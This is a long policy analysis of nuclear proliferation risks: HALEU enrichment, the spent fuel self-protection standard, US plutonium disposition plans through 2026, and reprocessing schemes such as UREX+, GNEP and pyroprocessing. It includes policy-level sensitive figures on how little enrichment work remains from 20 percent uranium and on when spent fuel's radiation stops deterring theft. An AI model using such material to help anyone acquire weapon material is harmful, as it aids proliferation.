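Forsberg and Kadak (2025), in *Reducing Proliferation Risks with High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuels in Reactors*, defended TRISO fuel, which consists of tiny uranium kernels sealed in layers of carbon and silicon carbide. They doubted that anyone could build a weapon with HALEU fuel and concluded that fresh TRISO fuel needs no more security than ordinary reactor fuel. Even if they are right, their conclusion about TRISO does not cover the Natrium and Aurora reactors, which are designed for metal fuel.

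The US weapons laboratories have said little in public. Lyman reports that their published studies describe direct use of HALEU in weapons as impractical but not impossible. That claim is weaker than his own, but it still gives little support to treating 20 percent as the enrichment level where the danger begins.

Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, gave the government's formal reply in January 2025. In *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* (Hruby, 2025), she wrote that the agency regularly evaluated HALEU, though most of the results were classified, and was completing plans to commission a National Academies report. She did not say whether the 20 percent limit was low enough, but she said the risk depended on the type of reactor and the form and quantity of the fuel as well as its enrichment, which suggests that a single enrichment limit may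 be the wrong tool. President Trump chose a new head for the agency that same month, and Maize called that person's priorities an open question.

### The head start for states with enrichment plants

A government that can enrich uranium has less reason to care whether HALEU works in a bomb as it is, because it can enrich the HALEU to weapons grade.

Enrichment companies measure effort in separative work units. More enriched uranium takes more units per kilogram, as GAO notes, but most of the effort comes at the beginning. In natural uranium, only about one atom in 140 is uranium-235. To reach 5 percent, a plant has to remove about 120 of the other 139 atoms. Going from there to 20 percent means removing only another 15, and going on to 90 percent only about four more. The work is not strictly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but it follows the same pattern:

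| Enrichment | Uranium atoms for each atom of uranium-235 | Share of the work to reach 90 percent already done |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.7 percent | 140 | none |
| 5 percent | 20 | about 70 percent |
| 10 percent | 10 | just over 80 percent |
| 20 percent | 5 | about 90 percent |
| 90 percent | 1.1 | all |

(The shares assume that the plant leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste, and they shift slightly if it leaves more or less.)

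A state that starts with 20 percent uranium therefore has about a third as much enrichment work left as one that starts with the same amount of uranium-235 in 5 percent fuel. It could finish in about a third of the time, or use a smaller plant that would be easier to hide. This is why Iran's enrichment to 20 percent caused so much alarm. Although they are confident in TRISO, Forsberg and Kadak acknowledge that a ton of HALEU would provide enough uranium-235 for multiple weapons if a state enriched it further.

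The lower limit that Kemp and colleagues propose would help less against states that can enrich uranium, because going from 10 percent to weapons grade takes less than a fifth of the total enrichment work. Their limit mainly protects against thieves and states that cannot enrich. For states that can, the amount of enriched uranium they keep and how closely inspectors watch their plants matter more. A world market for HALEU would make the inspectors' job harder, because it would give any country with centrifuges a commercial reason to enrich to just under 20 percent.

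### Supply and security rules in late 2026

The United States still produces little HALEU. Centrus Energy has made it since late 2023 in a single group of centrifuges at Piketon, Ohio, under a contract with the Department of Energy. In July 2026 the company signed a $900 million award to expand the plant and said it intended to move the existing centrifuges to commercial operation, according to Centrus Energy's *Centrus Signs Contract with Department of Energy for $900 Million Award* (2026). Hupp (2026) reported in *What Centrus Energy (LEU) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* that it had begun producing HALEU for commercial use by the time of the call on 5 November. The first centrifuge for the expansion left the factory in October, but the new capacity is not due to start until 2029, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus ships first centrifuge for Piketon plant expansion* (2026).

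Reactor companies are already buying the future output. In June, Centrus agreed to fuel up to five Aurora plants, with deliveries from 2029 (World Nuclear News, *Centrus, Oklo HALEU agreement to support reactor deployment*, 2026). In August, it agreed to enrich uranium for X-energy's Xe-100 reactors (World Nuclear News, *X-Energy and Centrus sign HALEU supply agreement*, 2026). Its September contract with Antares includes fuel for space and national security projects (World Nuclear News, *Antares, Centrus sign multi-year HALEU contract*, 2026).

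GAO found in August that the department had awarded $1.8 billion to two companies for HALEU capacity, and that supply might still fall short of demand in the near term. The department had not documented any analysis of whether its spending would be enough to start commercial production. NNSA is filling some of the gap by diluting surplus HEU from old weapons stocks to make HALEU for industry, as its *DNN Sentinel* (2026) describes. Making HALEU this way reduces the existing risk, because the uranium was far more dangerous before it was diluted.

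Fuel factories will need new licences as well. In June the NRC allowed Framatome's plant at Richland, Washington, to handle uranium enriched to just under 10 percent, up from 6.5 percent, and to make TRISO fuel. The new ceiling is within the limit that Kemp and colleagues want. But Framatome sees it as a step towards 20 percent and says it has already designed the equipment, according to World Nuclear News' *TRISO approval, HALEU pact advance US nuclear fuel* (2026).

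The security rules have changed much less than the market. The NRC acknowledged in 2023 that HALEU might require extra security measures, and the National Academies urged it that year to begin writing rules for them. An IAEA review that began in 2018 had concluded that the agency's existing security guidance was sufficient for advanced reactors. HALEU still appears to be capped at Category II, regardless of how much a site holds. If a later review moves it to Category I, operators will have to add guards and barriers at plants they designed without them. A lower enrichment limit of 10 to 12 percent would force some developers to redesign their reactors.

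## Radiation as a barrier: the spent fuel standard and how it weakens

Low enrichment protects uranium fuel before it goes into a reactor. Afterwards the fuel also contains plutonium, and the best-known obstacle to stealing it is the radiation from the fission products mixed in. A person standing a metre from a typical spent fuel assembly would receive a potentially fatal dose in less than half an hour. American regulators have therefore treated sabotage, rather than theft, as the threat to stored spent fuel. But the radiation halves about every 30 years, while the plutonium lasts for tens of thousands of years. Even when the dose is fatal, a thief may complete the theft before dying.

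### The self-protection threshold

Fission products give off gamma rays, which pass through clothing, flesh and thin metal. A fuel assembly, the bundle of rods that operators move as one piece, weighs between 250 and 670 kilograms in an ordinary reactor. Anyone who wants to move or cut up a spent assembly needs heavy shielding and remote-controlled tools.

Regulators measure the hazard in sieverts, a unit of radiation dose that reflects harm to the body. The NRC regards nuclear material as self-protecting if it gives off more than 1 sievert (100 rem) per hour at about a metre without shielding and is not readily separable from the radioactive material that comes with it. The Department of Energy uses the same dose rate.

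*Used Fuel Storage Security*, a 2010 paper by Durán, Garrett and Garrett from two American national laboratories, explains how the department arrived at its number. Officials took 3.5 sieverts as the dose that kills half the people who receive it. They wanted material to deliver that dose within three hours, and rounded the resulting rate to 1 sievert per hour.

Material above the threshold is exempt from most of the rules against theft. The Energy Department puts commercial spent fuel in its lowest security category, which requires little more than a locked area on a controlled site. The NRC demands more, including two physical barriers, but mainly to prevent a release of radioactivity.

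Once spent fuel fell below the threshold, the NRC's ordinary rules would base its protection on the quantity of plutonium, and the strictest category starts at 2 kilograms. A typical assembly from a pressurized-water reactor, the most common type, contains about 6 kilograms, and one from a boiling-water reactor contains about 2.5. A single assembly that had cooled enough could therefore need the same level of protection as separated plutonium.

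Critics object that the threshold is based on a lethal dose rather than an incapacitating one. Someone who receives 3.5 sieverts may die within weeks but can keep working in the meantime. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory looked for the dose that would prevent a person from finishing a task. Durán and colleagues report that doses of about 25 sieverts or more incapacitate people within minutes. A thief would receive 25 sieverts after 25 hours beside material at the threshold, or after about three hours beside a typical 30-year-old assembly.

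The Oak Ridge researchers concluded that a barrier of this kind needs about 100 sieverts per hour, while the official threshold is 1. Commercial fuel drops below 100 sieverts per hour within ten years of leaving the reactor. The researchers wrote that for spent research reactor fuel at the official threshold, "self-protection from a committed terrorist does not exist". The rules predate the 11 September 2001 attacks, and in 2010 the NRC was considering a higher threshold.

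The radiation still makes theft harder. Thieves who want to survive have to bring shielding and lifting equipment, and whoever extracts the plutonium faces the same hazard.

### When an assembly falls below the threshold

Between about 5 and 100 years after fuel leaves the reactor, most of its gamma radiation comes from one fission product, caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years. If D₀ is the dose rate at some reference date, the dose rate t years later is roughly:

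dose rate = D₀ × 2^(−t/30)

The values for D₀ come from *Evaluating Pu Disposition Forms Against the Standard*, a chapter of a 2000 National Academies report. Thirty years after discharge, a typical pressurized-water assembly delivers a dose of about 8 sieverts per hour at one metre, and a boiling-water assembly about 5.

The first of these has to fall by a factor of 8, which takes three halvings, or 90 years, so it reaches the threshold about 120 years after discharge. The second has to fall by a factor of 5, which takes about 70 years, so it reaches the threshold about 100 years after discharge.

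| Years since discharge | Pressurized-water assembly | Boiling-water assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 Sv per hour | 5 Sv per hour |
| 60 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 120 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 300 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

(The last row is only a rough guide, because other isotopes matter more once most of the caesium has gone.)

Durán and colleagues got similar times by extending an older set of calculations: about 100 years for boiling-water fuel and 120 to 150 for pressurized-water fuel. Their own newer calculations gave dose rates only about half as high, for reasons they could not fully explain. At half the dose rate, fuel reaches the threshold one half-life, or 30 years, sooner, and their slides give a new estimate of about 70 years. Fuel that produced more energy in the reactor takes longer to reach the threshold.

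The 70-year and 120-year estimates matter because the fuel is not going underground soon. The United States gave up its planned repository at Yucca Mountain and has no replacement. The NRC originally licensed storage sites for 20 years but has extended some licences to a total of 60, and its guidance suggested planning for as long as 300. American power reactors were already discharging fuel in 1968, and by the 70-year estimate, fuel from that year would reach the threshold around 2038.

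Durán and colleagues recommended that planners of very long storage stop counting on self-protection. That seems right, because a site that depends on radiation to deter thieves will need more guards as the radiation fades over the decades, and by then the reactor whose revenue paid for them may have closed.

### What the spent fuel standard requires

Governments have also used spent fuel as a benchmark for disposing of plutonium from nuclear weapons. When the Cold War ended, the United States and Russia had far more weapon plutonium than they needed. In 1994 a National Academies committee proposed making the surplus roughly as hard to acquire, process and use in weapons as the plutonium in commercial spent fuel. This became known as the spent fuel standard, and a second National Academies panel explained it in *Clarifying the Spent-Fuel Standard* (2000).

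The committee chose this level because the world already had hundreds of tonnes of plutonium in spent fuel. Surplus weapon plutonium that was easier to get than this would add to the danger. Making it much harder to get would bring little benefit, because a thief or a government could turn to the civilian material instead. The panel therefore called the standard a ceiling as well as a floor, and warned that waiting for a better option would leave the plutonium in a dangerous form for longer.

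Only intrinsic barriers count towards the standard. The panel looked at the smallest object that someone could carry off without first cutting or melting it, and ignored vaults, alarms, guards and ordinary shipping casks. If such protections counted, it argued, bars of pure plutonium in a strong enough vault would meet the standard.

The panel identified 11 barriers. Some make the object hard to steal, others make the plutonium hard to extract, and one, the mixture of plutonium isotopes, makes the plutonium awkward to use in a weapon. The panel rated each barrier against three threats: the owner taking the plutonium back for its own weapons, theft for another state, and theft by a terrorist or other non-state group.

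The panel did not rank radiation near the top. It rated the hazard to people removing the material "low" as a barrier against the owner, which has shielding and remote handling equipment, and "moderate" against thieves. Even the strongest radiation field would not incapacitate thieves at once if they took modest precautions, and some thieves, or the people who sent them, might not care about the dose.

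The panel gave more weight to how dilute the plutonium is. Spent fuel is only about 1 percent plutonium, so thieves who want a bomb's worth have to carry away everything mixed with it. The panel also gave high ratings to how hard it is to strip away the bulk at the scene, how hard the chemistry is, and how likely someone is to detect the work. None of the 11 barriers rated above "moderate" against the owner, consistent with INFCE's conclusion twenty years earlier about technical measures and governments.

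The panel called the standard necessary but not sufficient. It was necessary because guards and vaults might be unreliable, particularly in 1990s Russia, and because a government that leaves its plutonium in a convenient form gives others little reason to believe its disarmament is permanent. It was not sufficient because spent fuel itself needs guards, so plutonium that is only as hard to steal and process needs them too. The panel wanted this protection to increase as the radiation faded and reprocessing skills spread, and wanted the material eventually placed in a monitored repository.

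The standard is also relative, because the 1994 committee compared weapon plutonium with spent fuel 20 to 30 years old. An object that uses caesium-137 for its radiation barrier will lose that barrier at the same rate as the fuel. A century later, the two could still match but emit too little radiation to keep many people away.

### Mixed-oxide fuel against immobilised plutonium

The Energy Department was then pursuing two ways to meet the standard. One was to blend plutonium oxide with uranium oxide into mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel and use it once in a power reactor. The other was to immobilise the plutonium with radioactive waste. The panel compared the material each method would produce, assumed to be 10 years old, with typical 30-year-old spent fuel.

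| Item | Mass | Dose rate at one metre | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical spent fuel assembly | 250–670 kg | 5–8 Sv per hour | The reference |
| Spent MOX fuel, ordinary reactor | the same | 10–15 | Meets the standard |
| Spent MOX fuel, CANDU reactor | 24 kg | about 0.5 | Fails |
| CANDU fuel, modified and locked in a welded rack | about 1,000 kg | about 7 | Marginal |
| Immobilised plutonium in a canister | about 2,500 kg | about 5 | Depends on further tests |

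Spent MOX fuel from an ordinary reactor contains two to three times as much plutonium as normal spent fuel, which makes it a richer target. But it is also more radioactive and easier to detect, and the panel judged that the differences roughly cancelled out.

Fuel for CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, comes in bundles that one strong person could lift. After 10 years, a MOX bundle's radiation would be below the self-protection threshold. Thieves would need nearly 100 bundles to get as much plutonium as one canister of the immobilised form holds, but the panel still thought the bundles' small size and weak radiation put this fuel too far below the standard.

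The immobilised form was the hardest case. Workers would seal the plutonium into ceramic discs, stack the discs in steel cans, fix the cans inside a large canister, and pour molten radioactive glass around them. Each canister would hold about 28 kilograms of plutonium. The department preferred this design to mixing the plutonium into the glass because it was cheaper and fitted the equipment it already had.

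But the radioactivity would surround the plutonium instead of being mixed into it. If attackers could get the cans out, they could leave most of the weight and nearly all the radiation behind. A team at Sandia National Laboratories, asked to think like attackers, argued that skilled people might quickly remove the cans from an early version. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which led the design, replied that its newer version was highly resistant. The panel found no adequate basis for deciding between them and asked for physical tests.

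The immobilised plutonium would also keep its weapons-grade mix of isotopes, whereas a reactor changes the mix. A government could use recovered weapons-grade plutonium in existing bomb designs without new nuclear tests. The panel still thought the canister could meet the standard if it survived testing and if designers made it easier to detect any attempt to process its contents. The canister's radiation barrier was also uncertain, because a process for extracting the necessary caesium from old weapons waste had failed.

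### From the MOX plant to burial

The department dropped immobilisation in 2002 and relied on MOX alone. It started building a fuel factory at the Savannah River Site, a federal nuclear complex in South Carolina, but Energy Secretary Rick Perry ended the project in May 2018. The government had spent about $7 billion by then, according to the press release in nuclear-news' *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026).

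The reason was cost. Finishing with MOX would have cost $49 billion, compared with $20 billion for treating the plutonium as waste, according to Government Accountability Office figures cited in Markey (2026). The State of South Carolina (2018) sued within weeks, arguing that the department was defying Congress and had made the state a permanent store for weapons-grade plutonium.

The replacement plan was to dilute the plutonium with other material and bury it at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository deep in a New Mexico salt bed. In April 2024 NNSA (2024) confirmed the plan and its commitment to dispose of 34 tonnes. It also promised to keep removing plutonium from South Carolina, as a settlement with the state required.

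Diluted plutonium does not have the radiation barrier of spent fuel. NNSA ships it as "contact-handled" waste, meaning workers can handle the closed containers without heavy shielding. Its isotopic composition also remains weapons-grade. Its protection comes from dilution, guards and burial, and the 2000 panel would have counted only the dilution, so the method fits the spent fuel standard poorly. A sealed repository would still be a serious obstacle to thieves. The United States could dig the plutonium up again, but it has little reason to because it already has thousands of warheads.

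### The 2026 plan to offer plutonium to reactor companies

In May 2025, President Trump ordered a halt to dilution and burial, except where the government had legal obligations to South Carolina, and directed the department to offer the surplus to industry as reactor fuel instead. The same order revived reprocessing as national policy. Applications opened that October, and the department later chose five companies: Oklo, Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear. Negotiations over nearly 20 tonnes, or about 2,500 significant quantities, began on 27 May 2026.

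The Department of Energy (2026) says the plan will turn a multibillion-dollar liability into an asset that broadens the fuel supply and attracts private money. The companies would pay to design, build, run and dismantle the processing plants, and would have to submit detailed plans for security and safeguards. A spokesman told Nilsen (*Letting private companies use Cold War-era plutonium could set a dangerous precedent*) that the companies undergo checks on foreign ownership and that no plutonium will move until they meet every federal requirement. Oklo sees the plutonium as a way to start its first plants while enrichment capacity grows.

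Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked Trump to cancel the plan. Like Carter, he argued that the United States cannot discourage other countries from using plutonium if it uses plutonium itself. However, the countries most eager to reprocess ignored Carter's example.

Markey also cited the $29 billion difference between MOX and disposal. That estimate was for a programme the government would have paid for, so it does not show what taxpayers would spend now, but it does suggest how expensive plutonium fuel can be for whoever makes it. The government will still bear some costs, since the department announced in March that it would restart HB-Line, a plutonium processing facility at Savannah River, to support the current programme.

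Other critics doubt that start-ups can keep the material safe. Daniel Speyer, who teaches nuclear engineering at New York University, told Kovac (2026), in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*, that he was not convinced they could store it properly. Scott Roecker of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative noted that the United States had probably spent billions removing separated plutonium and HEU from countries that did not need them. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said he would worry less if he trusted the government to impose the right standards, according to Wilkins (2025), in *Trump Administration Providing Weapons Grade Plutonium to Sam Altman*.

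The source of the plutonium is also in dispute. Markey, Garamendi and Beyer (2025) wrote that the department was considering taking about 5 tonnes from reserve "pits", the plutonium cores of warheads, which the country might want to reuse. The department says that the surplus has no identified weapons use and lies outside every national security reserve. Markey also objected that Energy Secretary Chris Wright used to sit on Oklo's board. The department replied that Wright had resigned, given up unvested shares and taken no part in the selection.

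The spent fuel standard offers a way to judge the plan, though neither side has used it much. Running the plutonium through a reactor would leave it in spent fuel, where the 1994 committee wanted it, and make its isotopic mix less convenient for weapons, while burial would do neither. But the 2000 panel warned that a more resistant final form usually requires more handling, and that the gain has to justify the added risk. Under the plan, the plutonium would pass through private processing and fuel plants with almost no radiation barrier, and it could stay in that condition for years because no American power reactor now runs on plutonium fuel. If a company later reprocessed the spent fuel, the gain would be lost.

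Security in transit would depend partly on which agency's rules applied. In 2010, as Durán and colleagues noted, the NRC put a fresh MOX assembly with 4.5 percent plutonium in its top security category, while the Energy Department put the same assembly one level lower. The department has said that it, not the NRC, will authorise the new processing plants.

Congress and the courts could still intervene. An amendment proposed in the U.S. Senate (2025) would have barred the energy and defence departments from funding plutonium transfers to industry. In September 2026 the South Carolina Environmental Law Project (2026) wrote to the energy department on behalf of two watchdog groups and a man who lives near Savannah River. It demanded a new environmental review of the whole programme before any plutonium is transferred, and said its clients would consider legal action if the department did not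 answer within 30 days.

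## Reprocessing without pure plutonium: UREX+, the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership and pyroprocessing

Standard reprocessing turns a heavy, radioactive fuel assembly into pure plutonium that a person can carry. In the 2000s, American laboratories and the French nuclear industry promoted processes that would leave the plutonium mixed with other elements, and President George W. Bush built an international programme around them. Two groups of specialists tested the claim that such mixtures were much harder to turn into weapons, and both found that the added difficulty was small.

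### What comes out with the plutonium

Like CIVEX in 1978, the newer processes rely on radiation and the need for further chemical separation to hinder anyone who wants pure plutonium. Their products are much less radioactive than CIVEX's would have been, and they differ mainly in which elements stay with the plutonium.

COEX, a French variant of PUREX, leaves some of the uranium in. UREX+ is a family of American processes that first take out uranium and then divide up the rest in different ways. Pyroprocessing uses molten salt and an electric current instead of acid and solvents, and its product is a metal. Bari and colleagues describe the products as follows:

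| Process | What stays with the plutonium |
|---|---|
| PUREX | Nothing |
| UREX+2, UREX+3, UREX+4 | Neptunium |
| COEX | Uranium |
| UREX+2a, UREX+3a, UREX+4a | Uranium and neptunium |
| UREX+1a | Neptunium, americium and curium |
| UREX+1 | Neptunium, americium, curium and lanthanides |
| UREX+1b | Uranium, neptunium, americium and curium |
| Pyroprocessing | Uranium, neptunium, americium, curium and some lanthanides |

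Neptunium, americium and curium are transuranics, like plutonium. The lanthanides are a family of fission products, a few of which are strongly radioactive for some years. (A plant using UREX+1 would have to remove them before making fuel.)

The Energy Department's own advisers, nine specialists from the United States, France, Britain and Japan, made some of the boldest claims for UREX. In *An Evaluation of the Proliferation Resistant Characteristics of Light Water Reactor Fuel*, Baron, Brown and colleagues (2004) wrote that UREX had "the potential for a major nonproliferation advance". They thought it could bring a fuel cycle with recycling roughly up to the spent fuel standard.

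Much of that judgement depended on things other than the separation process. The committee wanted to put neptunium in the recycled fuel because a reactor turns some of it into plutonium-238, which makes the discharged plutonium less useful for weapons. It wanted americium for its radiation, and it counted on highly advanced safeguards that nobody had yet built. It also averaged part of its score over time, which gives a fuel cycle credit today for plutonium that reactors would destroy later. UREX had worked only in the laboratory. The committee accepted the 1980 American study's conclusion that no technical fix exists, but thought technical and institutional features together could help considerably.

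### How radioactive the mixture is

The department had gone further than its advisers, saying that UREX would leave the plutonium "unusable for weapons applications". Kang and von Hippel (2005), in *Limited Proliferation-Resistance Benefits from Recycling Unseparated Transuranics and Lanthanides*, checked whether the added elements would give off enough radiation to protect the plutonium. For typical modern reactor fuel stored for 20 years, they calculated the dose rate one metre from a one-kilogram metal ball of each material that a plant might extract. The last column below converts their results into the time a person would have to stand at that distance to receive 1 sievert.

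| Material (1 kg) | Dose rate at one metre | Time to receive 1 Sv |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon-grade plutonium | 0.001 mSv per hour | about 95 years |
| Plutonium from power-reactor fuel | 0.009 mSv per hour | about 13 years |
| All the transuranics together | 0.5 mSv per hour | about 80 days |
| Self-protection threshold | 1,000 mSv per hour | 1 hour |

The full mixture is about 60 times as radioactive as the plutonium in it, but it would have to be nearly 2,000 times more radioactive to reach the threshold. More than half of its dose comes from curium-244, which makes up less than 0.4 percent of the mixture and has a half-life of 18 years.

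Based on these figures, engineers can say that the mixture needs remote handling, and critics can say that its radiation would not deter a thief. A worker standing a metre from one kilogram would reach the American annual limit of 50 millisieverts in about 100 hours, so a fuel factory needs shielding, but a thief who spent a night beside it would receive only a few millisieverts, far too little to cause illness. Kang and von Hippel concluded that a weapons programme could separate the plutonium without radiation shielding, and that the other transuranics protected the plutonium hardly better than a little non-radioactive material would.

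They also asked whether the mixture would be hard to use in a weapon without further separation. It gives off about twice as much heat as the plutonium alone and about 90 times as many neutrons. Based on the US government's published statements about reactor-grade plutonium, they judged that these properties would be drawbacks but would not rule out a weapon.

That left the lanthanides, which advocates of pyroprocessing often cited. Only two of them matter here. Cerium-144, together with the element it decays into, would add about 8 sieverts per hour to a kilogram of transuranics extracted on the day the fuel left the reactor. But cerium-144 has a half-life of only 0.78 years, so t years later its contribution is roughly:

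dose rate = 8.2 × 2^(−t/0.78) sieverts per hour

It falls below the threshold in a little over two years and below a tenth of the threshold within five. Europium-154 has a longer half-life, about nine years, but pyroprocessing removes it. Keeping the europium would help little, because its dose rate starts at about 2.3 sieverts per hour for each kilogram of transuranics and would drop below the threshold after some 11 years. The median age of American spent fuel was already about 20 years by 2008.

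According to Lyman's *The Global Nuclear Energy Partnership* (2006), the department soon conceded to Congressman Edward Markey that the UREX+ mixture "would not meet the self-protection standard of spent fuel" and would need stringent protection. Argonne National Laboratory suggested switching to UREX+1, which keeps the lanthanides. Lyman inferred from an Idaho laboratory official's security rating of this product that it would also fall short of that standard. He added that a plant could get the same rating far more easily by diluting its plutonium with uranium to below 10 percent, and that neither step would do much to stop a terrorist theft.

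### The Global Nuclear Energy Partnership

The Bush administration launched the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership (GNEP) in February 2006, knowing that the new processes were not ready. Under the plan, the United States and other countries with advanced nuclear industries would supply fresh fuel to everyone else and take back the spent fuel if the customers gave up enrichment and reprocessing. Only the United States, Britain, China, France, Japan and Russia would reprocess, and they would eventually stop separating pure plutonium.

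Waste was at least as strong a motive as proliferation. The law limited the planned repository at Yucca Mountain to 70,000 tonnes until a second one opened, and the department expected American reactors to have produced that much spent fuel by about 2010. Transuranics generate most of the long-term heat that limits how closely waste can be packed in a repository. GAO's *Global Nuclear Energy Partnership* (2008) cites an Argonne estimate that recycling them could let a repository hold the waste from almost six times as much fuel. Also storing caesium and strontium separately for about 300 years might raise that to a hundred times.

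Ordinary reactors can recycle transuranics only once or twice, so the plan needed fast reactors, which use higher-energy neutrons and can burn the material repeatedly. The department first proposed a medium-sized reprocessing plant, fast reactor and research centre, which it estimated would cost $4.2 billion to $9.7 billion. The reprocessing plant would use UREX+1a, which keeps all the transuranics together.

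Within months the department changed its mind. In August 2006 it asked companies to propose full-scale plants, and Dennis Spurgeon, the assistant secretary in charge, told reporters that he would consider anything that did not separate pure plutonium. Lyman and von Hippel report in *Reprocessing Revisited* that the offer explicitly included COEX, whose product would be about half plutonium and half uranium. Four groups of companies shared up to $60 million to draw up designs. Two of them proposed making mixed plutonium and uranium fuel for existing reactors, which the department's strategic plan had ruled out in January 2007.

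COEX technically kept the promise not to separate pure plutonium, but it gave up nearly all of the radiation barrier. An Argonne report quoted by Lyman and von Hippel called its proliferation resistance "debatable", because most fuel chemists know how to separate uranium and plutonium. Pochon recommends COEX because its product needs further work before anyone could use it in a weapon, which gives security forces more time to find stolen material. That is a reasonable argument about theft, but GAO noted that someone could extract the plutonium from such a mixture without heavy shielding, so the extra time might be short.

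GAO reviewed both versions of the programme in April 2008. It thought the original plan could meet its goals if the technology worked, but criticised the schedule. The department meant to build the reprocessing plant before finishing about 20 years of research on the fuel the plant was supposed to make, so the plant might have produced material in the wrong form. The faster plan had a worse problem, because recycling plutonium in existing reactors would increase a repository's capacity by only about 10 percent, compared with almost 600 percent for the advanced technology.

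The plan would also cost taxpayers far more than the department had hoped. Scaling up the cost of Japan's $20 billion plant at Rokkasho gave an estimate of about $44 billion for an American plant that could handle 3,000 tonnes a year. None of the companies offered to pay for the first fast reactor. GAO recommended that the department reconsider its preference for full-scale plants. Officials replied that building early would give the United States influence over other countries' programmes sooner.

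A National Academies committee had already been harsher. In its October 2007 review, all the members agreed that GNEP "should not go forward", though two dissented from parts of the review (National Academies). World Nuclear News' *End GNEP, focus on start ups, says US panel* reported that the committee found the technologies "too early in development" for commercial plants and the programme's peer review insufficient. Spurgeon answered that the review rested on a "fundamental misconception" of the administration's intentions (AIP's *NRC Committee Highly Critical of Administration GNEP Nuclear Energy Plan* (2007)). The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the committee was not hostile to nuclear power. Fifteen members wanted to continue the smaller research programme that had preceded GNEP, but not to commit to building a major plant until there was a clear economic, security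 or environmental reason.

### The bargain abroad

The international side of GNEP weakened too. Countries objected to giving up technology, so the partnership assured them in its statement of principles that they "would not give up any rights". By early 2008, twenty countries had joined the United States on those terms. Sixteen of the twenty had no nuclear weapons, and eight of those had no nuclear power plants either.

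The offer to take back spent fuel was also in doubt. France and Britain had always returned the waste from foreign fuel to the customer, because their voters would not let it stay, and nearly all those customers had decided not to renew their contracts. The White House hoped that Russia would keep the waste instead. Two months after the launch, a spokesperson for Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, said the company was no longer interested in taking foreign spent fuel unless Russia had supplied it.

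The French company Areva announced plans to develop reprocessing plants for export to at least a dozen countries. Lyman believed such a plan would have been unthinkable before GNEP. In May 2007 the United States dropped its objection to other countries using PUREX indefinitely, which removed much of the pressure on them to adopt the new processes.

Lyman saw a central contradiction in the programme. He asked why proliferation-resistant technology was needed if only trustworthy countries would reprocess, and why it was too dangerous to export if it really was resistant. Officials told him privately that the technology was meant to stop terrorists. That answers the first question, since thieves can strike in any country, but a process that protects plutonium only against thieves gives no reason to let more governments have it.

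Congress refused to fund any construction in the 2008 budget. On 15 April 2009 President Obama's Energy Department said it would not continue the domestic programme but would keep doing long-term research (Nuclear Engineering International's *US GNEP programme dead DOE confirms*). In June it cancelled the environmental study, which had drawn more than 14,500 comments (Department of Energy's *Notice of Cancellation of the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership*, 2009). Congress had provided $145 million that year for further research on fuel cycles and waste. By then 25 countries had joined the partnership, according to World Nuclear News' *Fatal blow to GNEP?*. The United States had built none of the three facilities.

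### Ranking the processes

In July 2009, a few weeks after the cancellation, Bari and colleagues, from six national laboratories and the contractor QinetiQ, presented a broader test than the dose calculations. Their results also went into the government's draft assessment of GNEP. They assumed each type of plant was in a country without nuclear weapons, under full IAEA inspection. They used the Generation IV International Forum's method to examine how that country's government, or a group of thieves, might obtain one significant quantity of plutonium.

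The processes fell into four groups, which the team labelled W to Z in order of increasing risk:

- W: pyroprocessing and UREX+1b
- X: UREX+1 and UREX+1a
- Y: COEX, UREX+2a, UREX+3a and UREX+4a
- Z: UREX+2, UREX+3 and UREX+4, which were essentially as risky as PUREX

For a government, the differences between groups W, X and Y were "not very significant", and even the safest group was only slightly better than PUREX. The government could purify the product somewhere else, or break out and convert the plant within days or weeks if it had prepared. The team applied this conclusion to countries that could already design and run such a complex plant. A country that had bought its plant and depended on foreign engineers might need longer.

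The gain against thieves was larger. They would have to do the extra chemistry, and they would also have more to carry, because a plant would probably store the more dilute mixtures in larger packages than plutonium alone or plutonium with neptunium. Heat and radiation would make the products of groups W and X the hardest to handle. But even with the lanthanides left in, the team doubted that the radiation dose would deter someone willing to accept injury. Every product on the list, from pure plutonium to the pyroprocessing mixture, belonged in the top security category.

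COEX and the UREX+ variants in groups Y and Z also leave americium and curium in separate streams, sometimes with neptunium. The team considered these materials potentially attractive to states and thieves. Lyman noted that the department's rules already required operators to guard separated neptunium and americium as if they were weapon material.

Inspectors would have more trouble as well. They estimate the plutonium in pipes and waste partly by counting the neutrons it gives off, and curium gives off so many that it can hide the plutonium's signal. The IAEA had already admitted that accounting alone could not reliably detect the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium from a large PUREX plant, according to Lyman and von Hippel. Baron and colleagues had hoped that neptunium would make measurement easier, because it produces a decay product that instruments could use as a tracer. Bari's team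 expected some of the processes to need considerable work on new inspection methods. A mixture that is slightly harder to use in a weapon but much harder to measure could therefore increase the overall risk of proliferation.

The team therefore recommended improving safeguards and limiting reprocessing to a few countries with strong non-proliferation records. Because the processes differed so little in proliferation risk, it suggested choosing between them on other grounds, such as waste management.

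### Pyroprocessing and South Korea

Pyroprocessing did best in the ranking and has lasted the longest. Argonne developed it for the Integral Fast Reactor, a design in which each group of reactors would have its own small plant to reprocess spent metal fuel into new fuel. In 1992 a study for the State and Energy departments described several ways to use such a plant to produce relatively pure plutonium. Congress ended the reactor programme in 1994, but in 2001 an energy task force under Vice President Dick Cheney recommended pyroprocessing as a way to reduce waste and "enhance proliferation resistance".

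South Korea was the first real test of whether Washington believed this. The country had little room left for spent fuel, and it resented that the United States let Japan reprocess. But it had earlier sought a French reprocessing plant and a Canadian research reactor similar to those that India and Israel used to make plutonium for weapons. It gave up the plant in 1976 and cancelled the reactor order, both at American request. In 2004 it admitted that its scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 without telling the IAEA.

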